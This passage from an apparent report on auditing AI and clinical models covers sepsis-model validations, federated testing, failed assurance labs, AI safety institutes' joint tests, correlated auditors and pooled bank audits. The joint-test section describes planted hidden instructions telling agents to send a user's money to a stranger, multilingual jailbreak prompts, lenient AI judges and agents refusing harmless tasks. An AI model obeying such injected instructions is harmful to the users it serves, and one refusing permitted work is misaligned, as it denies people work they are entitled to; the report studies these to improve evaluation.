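| Only those before staff ordered a treatment or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a treatment or test before the patient met the criteria. The model can pick up such orders from the record, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from clinicians who already suspected it. The earliest predictions also used less data, which may explain part of the drop. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model benefited patients. That is possible even with a mediocre AUC, because the benefit also depends on what staff do after an alert. To compare results, hospitals must first agree on who counts as having sepsis and the time after which predictions no longer count.

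### Nine hospitals with nine results

The next study applied one method at nine hospitals and covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that very sick patients resemble patients with sepsis even when they don't have it.

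Patel and colleagues' results for each hospital mostly fit this pattern. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, both under 5%. But one hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of only 0.60, while another with 8.2% reached 0.70, so a hospital could not have predicted its AUC from its sepsis rate alone.

Chance explains almost none of this spread, because even the smallest hospital contributed about 34,000 encounters. Patel and colleagues combined the nine results with two from Michigan and estimated that 99.7% of the variation between them reflected real differences. Their pooled AUC was 0.65. (The periods of the two Michigan studies overlap, so the pool probably counts many stays twice, though this hardly moves the average.)

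The pooled figure is good evidence against Epic's claim, since none of the 11 results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. But it is a poor guide to how well the tool would work at another hospital, where the AUC might be 0.72 or barely better than guessing.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, combining many small decision trees, and a hospital group can retrain it on its own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The researchers analysed each site's data separately by the same method and shared no patient records between sites. To make the sites comparable, they chose the cut-off that gave a sensitivity of 60% at each one.

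| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis patients excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

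The new version beat the old one at every site. But the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 2021 study suggests, because the old version did better on these patients than in that study, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

Differences in which patients were included probably explain part of the gap. The four health systems included emergency visits, many of which last only a few hours and end with the patient going home. These patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The new model's AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A model can therefore have a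 higher AUC at a hospital with a busy emergency department than at a referral centre, even if it works equally well on similar patients at both.

Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at predicting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are harder to recognise. This fits the higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department.

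The bottom row of the table reflects how quickly each hospital gets blood results. Epic advises users to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. If those patients are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Michigan might reduce that loss by running blood tests sooner, without changing the model.

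The definition of sepsis affected the results almost as much as the choice of site. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same encounters and counted 5,832 cases under the first (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under the second (0.85) and 2,366 under the third (0.94). In the four-system test, staff saw the new model's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have helped make the model's predictions come true. Dutta's study avoided this problem because Mass General Brigham hid the scores from clinicians.

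### What a hospital still has to check

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The four-system study gives them a strong reason to switch, and they do not each need to repeat it. But they cannot use its results to set their own alert cut-offs. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of the sepsis patients in the test, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. Staffing also matters, because at those cut-offs staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

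Retraining is another difficulty because it leaves each hospital group with its own version of the model. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 of its own encounters. All four hospital groups in the other study had also retrained theirs, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without retraining. A hospital that accepts their report instead of running its own test would be relying on results from versions it does not use.

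A local check can be small. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about 50 each. With 50 cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A check of that size could not reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 55% from one of 65%, but it would reveal an alert that catches only a quarter of cases.

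Checks for bias need more data, so they benefit most from data sharing between hospitals. Wong and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences in accuracy beyond those explained by each group's sepsis rate. But each health system had only 30 to 68 Asian patients with sepsis, for a total of 198. Accuracy estimates are less precise for groups as small as those at a single health system. In the results of Dutta and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.85 to 0.94 for a group with 36 sepsis cases, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 for 209 Asian patients.

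Local results also go out of date. Sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

### Sending the model to each hospital

Hospitals could test Epic's model separately because it was already running on their computers. For a product they have not installed, they can use federated evaluation, in which each hospital receives the trained model, runs it on local data, and sends back only its performance scores. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for this, designed by the non-profit MLCommons.

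A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, first defines the medical task, the correct answers and the measures. Each hospital converts its records to a common format with software from the committee, and labels them. The vendor packages its model in a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on different computers. Each hospital downloads the container, runs it and reviews the results before uploading them. One competition to outline brain tumours on scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents.

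The vendor has to adapt its model to the common format, pass a compatibility test and let other organisations run the model on their own machines. The last requirement may deter vendors that fear copying, and MedPerf's protection for models was still in development in 2023. A container can instead send each case to a model on the vendor's servers, but then patient data leaves the hospital. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version of MedPerf that uses confidential computing to isolate the test without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

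The technology still leaves room for doubt about what the scores mean. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) criticises MedPerf for lacking a complete way to translate between hospitals' data formats and terms, which leaves much of that work to whoever creates each benchmark. Hospitals also decide whether to upload their results, so the pooled results could leave out embarrassing ones.

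Hospitals can add up their counts of caught and missed cases to calculate an overall sensitivity, but they cannot calculate an overall AUC from their separate AUCs, because the overall AUC also depends on comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

Public benchmarks are cheaper because hospitals don't have to run anything. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares medical AI models on a collection of these benchmarks, and its ten highest-ranked models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. But a model gets the same benchmark score whichever hospital is thinking of buying it, so the score can't show differences between hospitals like those between Michigan and MetroHealth.

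### The plan for shared laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, wanted to do much of this testing for hospitals. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. CHAI planned about 30 laboratories, with report cards in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. Members such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford would house the laboratories (Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*).

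Critics objected that established companies and hospitals would be judging their competitors. The venture capital firm a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic steered CHAI and could keep start-ups out of the market. Republican members of Congress warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against outsourcing its work to a group that didn't guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Others worried about developers' intellectual property, especially at laboratories in academic hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes the dispute in detail.

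CHAI answered that the laboratories would not take part in government regulation. Its draft certification rules required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and to protect data and intellectual property, according to Healthcare IT News' *CHAI*. Disclosure would have warned readers that a laboratory had a stake in a product, but would not have stopped the laboratory from testing that product or a rival's. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking how laboratories would disclose conflicts and who would pay for the tests. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year.

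CHAI abandoned the network in early 2025, and Anderson now calls the idea a misstep. He told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals cared less about testing tools before purchase than about monitoring those already in use. One wealthy hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. This explanation is convenient for CHAI, and an executive who had worked closely with the group blamed it for failing to deliver. But the explanation also fits the sepsis studies, in which hospitals could learn much of what they needed to know only from their own patients.

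The closest CHAI came to producing a laboratory was a 2025 partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The partnership tests heart failure models on the schools' data but cannot validate models locally for other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. CHAI's other early partners mostly sold software for managing AI tools within a hospital.

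The political objections continued after the plan ended. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA wrote that they would not let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the group. In February 2026, CHAI told its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller laboratory, which will validate only models for cardiovascular and related diseases.

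## Joint tests of one AI model, and whether more auditors find more

Governments have also set up institutes to test the most capable AI models. In November 2024, ten of these institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network has published three joint tests. These were evaluations rather than audits, because the institutes wanted to compare their methods and did not judge any model against a standard. But they show in unusual detail what happens when several official bodies test the same model.

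### Three institutes, three scores

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks: school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a multilingual test that only the US institute ran.

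On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted the final number from each one. After they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

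On the reading test, the institutes varied their instructions on purpose.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US and UK scores differ by 9.4 points, although each has a margin of error below half a point. Those margins cover only chance variation within one set-up. Someone who read only the UK result would not have known that another reasonable test gave a much higher score. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the US test and failed the other two.

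Both results are valid. The US team spent extra time on its prompts to get the best performance out of the model, which suits a test of dangerous abilities. Basic instructions may be closer to what an ordinary customer would write. The institutes concluded that joint testers should settle such choices beforehand, for example by registering their methods before seeing results.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

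The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led this part, and the UK led a separate test of hacking skills, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

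The institutes started from 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They produced over 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

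A third model, the judge, labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. Singapore chose a judge from a different model family to avoid bias towards models in the judge's own family. Staff at the institutes then labelled the responses in the languages they knew, and their labels determined the published scores.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model is which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

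The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. Disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning but still supplied the harmful information, and the judge accepted the warning. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

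Human labels had problems too. Most languages had few annotators. Canada's team judged the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer worked as tests in another country. For example, one tested whether the model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

For the hacking test, the UK ran everything on its own software, Inspect, with prompts that the institutes had agreed beforehand. This saved much of the work of reconciling results that the pilot had required, but it also removed the check that separate set-ups provide. Singapore's low maths score in the pilot came to light only because two other institutes had built their own set-ups. When one institute runs the tests and the others study its output, an error in the set-up affects everyone's conclusions equally. Australia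 and Japan partly restored this check in the language test by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese prompts in slightly different computing environments.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The nine members other than the US took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK again led those on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

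Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third set was risky because the request was vague, for instance when two possible recipients had the same name. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation, and most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks.

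| | Chat, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average safe results, better model | 85% | 46% |
| Average safe results, weaker model | 74% | 23% |
| Disagreement between humans and AI judges | Up to 19% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop in safe results is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The July scoring also mixed safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the vague requests, if it could not use the tools. The agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A pass rate of 23% therefore does not mean that an agent did harm in the other 77% of cases.

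The exercise also could not rank languages precisely. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and Singapore ran the tests only once in each language.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. In February, annotators had worked from a sheet that included the judge's verdict. Singapore separated the annotations from the verdicts in July so that annotators would be less influenced, so the February figures may understate how often humans and AI judges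 disagree.

In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the length limit added almost no successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse. The full report identifies it as Model E, but the UK's summary identifies it as Model F.

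Chance affected the results more than most settings did. On the easier of the two benchmarks, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% and 57% of tasks. Two auditors with identical set-ups who each tried such a task once could easily have reported opposite results. Faults in the test environment also affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed.

### What the other institutes contributed

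In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classified every member's role and found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise. Kenya moved from labelling responses to writing tasks, but Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring instruments. The AI judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

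Most of the benefit of having more institutes therefore came from covering more languages rather than from having several people check the same result. Australia, Japan and Korea reviewed Singapore's English labels, but no team reviewed another country's labels in any other language.

Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. Later that year the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and turned to writing guidance. After a meeting in San Diego, members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and make their results repeatable (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They had not settled how to test a deployed system rather than a model, the problem the 20 employers face. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026 (UK AISI,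 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

### Joint tests before release

The network's published exercises used models that were already available. The US and UK institutes have also tested models together before release, with access the developers granted voluntarily. In late 2024 they ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the earlier models it compared solved 35%. EU law separately provides for joint investigations by public authorities.

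In 2025, both institutes tested OpenAI products again. OpenAI reported that the US team had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take control of a user's session. The UK team examined safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. Adding the UK team was useful largely because it was looking for a different kind of problem.

### When another auditor helps

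The benefit of having several auditors look for the same flaw depends on how often they all miss it. Suppose each auditor has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and so a 40% chance of missing it. If three auditors succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

But auditors often share methods, training and test questions. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all three succeed or fail together, and that they are independent in the rest. The chance that all of them miss the flaw is then

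0.75 × 0.064 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.148, or 14.8%.

| Auditors | Flaw missed if independent | Flaw missed if they act as one in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

In the right-hand column, the figure never falls below 10%, however many auditors the client hires. A tenth auditor adds almost nothing, and the client would gain more by replacing one of the first three with someone who works differently.

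Extra auditors also raise more false alarms. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing a sound system. If one adverse verdict is enough to fail a system, three independent auditors will fail a sound one 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time. Other rules for combining verdicts reduce that figure but miss more flaws. The last column again assumes that the auditors act as a single auditor in a quarter of cases.

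| A system fails if | Flawed systems caught | Sound systems failed | With overlap: caught / wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only auditor objects | 60% | 5% | – |
| Any one of three objects | 93.6% | 14.3% | 85.2% / 11.9% |
| At least two of three object | 64.8% | 0.7% | 63.6% / 1.8% |
| All three object | 21.6% | 0.01% | 31.2% / 1.3% |

A majority vote among three auditors mainly prevents false alarms, and catches few more flaws than a single auditor does. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common flaws are and how much harm they do. If 100 of 1,000 systems were flawed and the auditors were independent, failing a system whenever any one auditor flagged it would catch about 29 more flawed systems than a majority vote, but would also fail about 122 more sound ones. The any-one rule is therefore better if letting a flawed system through does more than about four times as much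 harm as failing a sound one.

Hiring more auditors can make the published result less reliable if the vendor chooses which report to release. If a vendor hires three auditors separately and shows customers only the most favourable report, customers see a failure only when all three object. If each auditor independently clears a flawed system 40% of the time, customers see a clean report for that system 78.4% of the time, compared with 40% if the vendor had hired one auditor and published the result.

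Auditors who can exchange evidence can use it to resolve disagreements instead of voting. In the pilot, the three original maths scores had an average of 93.7% and a median of 94.8%. Both were below the 96% that two of the institutes measured after the teams had compared transcripts and corrected the error. The same approach can work for verdicts. Suppose a single objection leads to a second examination, which confirms 95% of real flaws and dismisses 80% of false alarms. Three independent auditors would then catch 88.9% of flawed systems and wrongly fail 2.9% of sound ones. The second examination must be able to overturn a finding on the evidence, and the vendor should not conduct it.

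### Free-riding in audits of company accounts

These calculations assume that an auditor works just as hard when others are examining the same system. If two auditors relax and each finds only 35% of flaws, together they miss 42%, more than the 40% missed by a single auditor who finds 60%.

Accountants have tested this concern in practice. France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966, and in 1984 it extended the rule to companies that publish consolidated accounts. The two auditors, who come from separate firms, divide the work, review each other's share and sign one opinion. Denmark had a similar requirement for listed companies from 1930 until 2005, when it made the second auditor optional.

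Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled how two audit firms decide how much evidence to gather. Each firm pays for its own work, but both benefit when that work prevents an expensive mistake. They show that a joint audit by a large firm and a small one may produce less precise evidence than an audit by the large firm alone.

In a simplified example, each unit of evidence reduces expected damages from a faulty audit by $100,000. A large firm's first unit costs $1,000 to gather, its second $2,000, and so on. Working alone, the firm would stop at 100 units, because the next would cost more than it saves. If two large firms share the damages equally, each saves only $50,000 per unit and stops at 50, so the total is still 100. If one of them is instead a small firm whose costs rise twice as fast, it stops at 25 and the total falls to 75.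 Each firm gathers less than it would alone, without breaking any rule, because the other receives half the benefit of its evidence.

Deng and colleagues also identify a risk to independence, which they call internal opinion shopping. A company with two auditors can look for the one more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment and use that auditor's view to press the other.

Studies of French companies give mixed evidence on whether the pairing matters in the way the model predicts. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found that companies with two auditors from the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, had less inflated earnings than those with only one. They measured this by abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain. But Lobo, Paugam, Zhang and Casta (2017) found that among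 companies with poor results, those with one Big Four auditor and one smaller auditor were more likely to write down goodwill, the premium paid for acquired businesses, than those with two Big Four auditors. This suggests that the mixed pairs were stricter in that setting. Companies choose their own auditors, so some of these differences may come from the companies rather than the audits.

Denmark's change in the law offers a better comparison. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found that joint audits there had cost more, with no significant difference in quality as measured by abnormal accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2014) found that companies saved money in the short term by dropping their second auditor, but only if one of the two firms had previously dominated the audit. This fits the free-riding explanation that the minor firm collects a fee and contributes little. The savings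 may also reflect discounts that the remaining firm offered to keep the client.

Abnormal accruals are a crude measure and could miss a rare fraud that only a second auditor would have found. Still, Danish companies paid for a second auditor for decades, and researchers have struggled to find a benefit. Employers have more reason to hire two firms to audit their hiring tool if the firms have different skills, such as statistics and security. Each firm's work is then easier to identify, and neither can rely on the other to cover its subject. If both must cover the same subject, the contract can require each to record its findings before seeing the other's.

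### Grading an auditor's independence

Two firms with different owners may still use the same AI model to examine a system, and it may be the model that the system runs on. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose reporting this by grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. They use "substrate" to mean the components an AI system depends on, including its underlying model, safety filters, tools and hosting.

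| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The same model version, tools and hosting | The audited agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | The provider or operator, who holds the logs |
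| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody undetected, once the record is signed and lodged with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component | Nobody undetected, even before signing, unless the secure hardware fails |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a dishonest auditee needs only one weak point. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the auditee's own model and relies on the agent's account of its actions, the audit gets a 0. An auditor who won't disclose which model they use scores at most 1 on the second scale. That cap would apply to the network's July report, which does not name the models that acted as agents and judges.

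Their mathematics follows the same logic as the example with three auditors. If the auditee and an auditor each miss a flaw with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

At ρ = 0 this is the independent case, and at ρ = 1 the auditor adds nothing. They also borrow a formula from survey sampling, in which n equally correlated opinions are worth

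n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 any number of auditors is worth at most two. In one published experiment they cite, nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. A choice of different vendors therefore helps less than it seems to. The network's AI judges, too, tended to make the same kind of lenient mistake.

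The second formula can still underestimate the share of flaws missed, because it measures the precision of an average. In the earlier example the correlation is 0.25, so the formula treats ten auditors as equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones. Three independent auditors would miss 6.4% of flaws, but the ten correlated auditors miss 10%.

To compare arrangements, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed values for how strongly misses overlap at each grade and how often a team reports what it finds. They then calculated what share of the flaws the auditee missed would be caught and reported by an audit, for the type of flaw that the audit handles worst.

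| Audit | Grades | Flaws caught, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team using the auditee's model and ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| External firm using the auditee's model, with signed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different technology and fully protected evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| External firm with the same technology and evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |

By these figures, an internal team with its own technology does almost six times as well as an outside firm that borrows the auditee's model. That would be a problem for rules that define independence only by ownership and payment, but the figures follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them in real audits. The 51.6% falls to 30.6% if the auditor's technology is less distinct than assumed on some types of flaw. The estimates also ignore false alarms and leave out whatever human auditors find by themselves.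 The second omission favours arrangements with better software.

It is also uncertain whether there is a miss rate that a group of similar auditors can never get below. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept a criticism from a researcher named Toeda that the same correlation between pairs of auditors is compatible with very different results for larger groups. If each auditor misses 10% of flaws and the correlation is 0.44, nine of them could together miss 4.6% if there are some flaws no auditor can find, or 0.9% if flaws range from easy to hard and none is impossible to find. Experiments with at least three auditors would be needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

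Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. Those with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three numbers. They also want auditors to state what each important record covers, since a perfectly protected log may include only part of what happened. Their scheme allows an AI system to collect evidence, but a named person must sign the opinion and be free to withhold it.

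New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first scale, so an auditor can qualify even if they check a hiring tool with the same AI model the tool was built on. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest adding minimum grades for the other two scales. Employers sharing an audit could already require each bidder to list the models it will use.

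## Pooled audits of shared technology suppliers in finance

European banks already audit shared technology suppliers together, under contracts that give each bank the right to inspect the supplier. The 20 employers in the hiring example could do this only with their vendor's consent. The published bank audits cover security and reliability rather than bias, but they show what customers can get from a technology company when they organise, and what legal support they need first.

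### Why banks share

Banks rent computing power, software and identity checks from many of the same companies, so one supplier's failure can disrupt many banks at once. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) warned of this risk in November 2026, and that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third party. The share was higher, at a third, for failures of information and communication technology (ICT) at financial firms, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

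If every bank examines the supplier separately, most of them ask the same questions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, complains in *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) that teams keep rebuilding the same evidence with slight variations, which adds cost and delay but little safety. FINOS has an interest in making this complaint because it is promoting its own shared set of controls, but the arithmetic supports the complaint. If 40 institutions each audited three cloud providers once a year, the providers would host 120 audits, compared with three if the institutions pooled them. The extra audits would catch few additional mistakes if all the auditors read the same documents with the same checklist.

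Small institutions also pool audits because they could not do the work alone. In a talk published by the software company HashiCorp, a speaker from the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse called the company "a pretty small institute" and said an audit of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft would be far too big for it.

### What DORA requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its strictest contract rules cover technology that supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances or services. Under Article 30 of the act, the contract for such technology must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Other contract terms may not hinder those rights, and the supplier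 must cooperate fully with inspections on its premises.

The act relaxes this in two cases. A bank and its supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights, for instance because an inspector might see another bank's data on a shared server. A very small firm can also agree to let an independent third party appointed by the supplier do the auditing.

Article 28 requires each bank to decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to cover. If the technology is complex, the bank must check that its auditors have the necessary skills, and this requirement expressly covers "a pool of auditors". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and lists the audit methods a bank may use.

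| Method | Who arranges it | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's internal auditors, or an auditor it appoints | The bank | None beyond the general rules |
| A pooled audit or pooled technical test | Several customers of the supplier | "Where appropriate" |
| A certificate from a third party | Usually the supplier | "Where appropriate", never the only evidence over time, and subject to eight conditions |
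| An audit report that the supplier makes available | The supplier | The same as for certificates |

A pool may include firms outside finance that use the same supplier. Its members can do the audit themselves or appoint someone.

The eight conditions would serve as a checklist for any institution that receives a vendor's certificate. The bank must

- be satisfied with the supplier's audit plan;
- make sure that the certificate or report covers the systems and controls that the bank itself considers important;
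- read it critically, and check that it is not out of date;
- make sure that later versions will still cover the key systems;
- be satisfied that the auditor is competent;
- be satisfied that the auditor followed recognised standards and tested whether the key controls work in practice;
- have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope;
- have a contractual right to carry out its own audits, alone or in a pool.

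Under the last condition, a bank may rely on its supplier's paperwork only if the bank also has the right to audit the supplier itself, so a supplier that offers a certificate instead of audit rights does not meet the rule.

Institutions that share an audit each keep their own legal responsibility. Under DORA, a bank remains "fully responsible" for its legal obligations whatever services it buys from suppliers. In 2025 someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, whether the financial customers that wholly own a supplier could replace their individual audits with a regular joint one if the supplier's general meeting approved the choice of auditor. EIOPA's reply, *DORA 252*, accepts pooled audits and lets the owners coordinate their decisions. But each institution's management body remains responsible for approving the auditor, frequency, scope and methodology, and each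 institution must keep the right to conduct its own audit.

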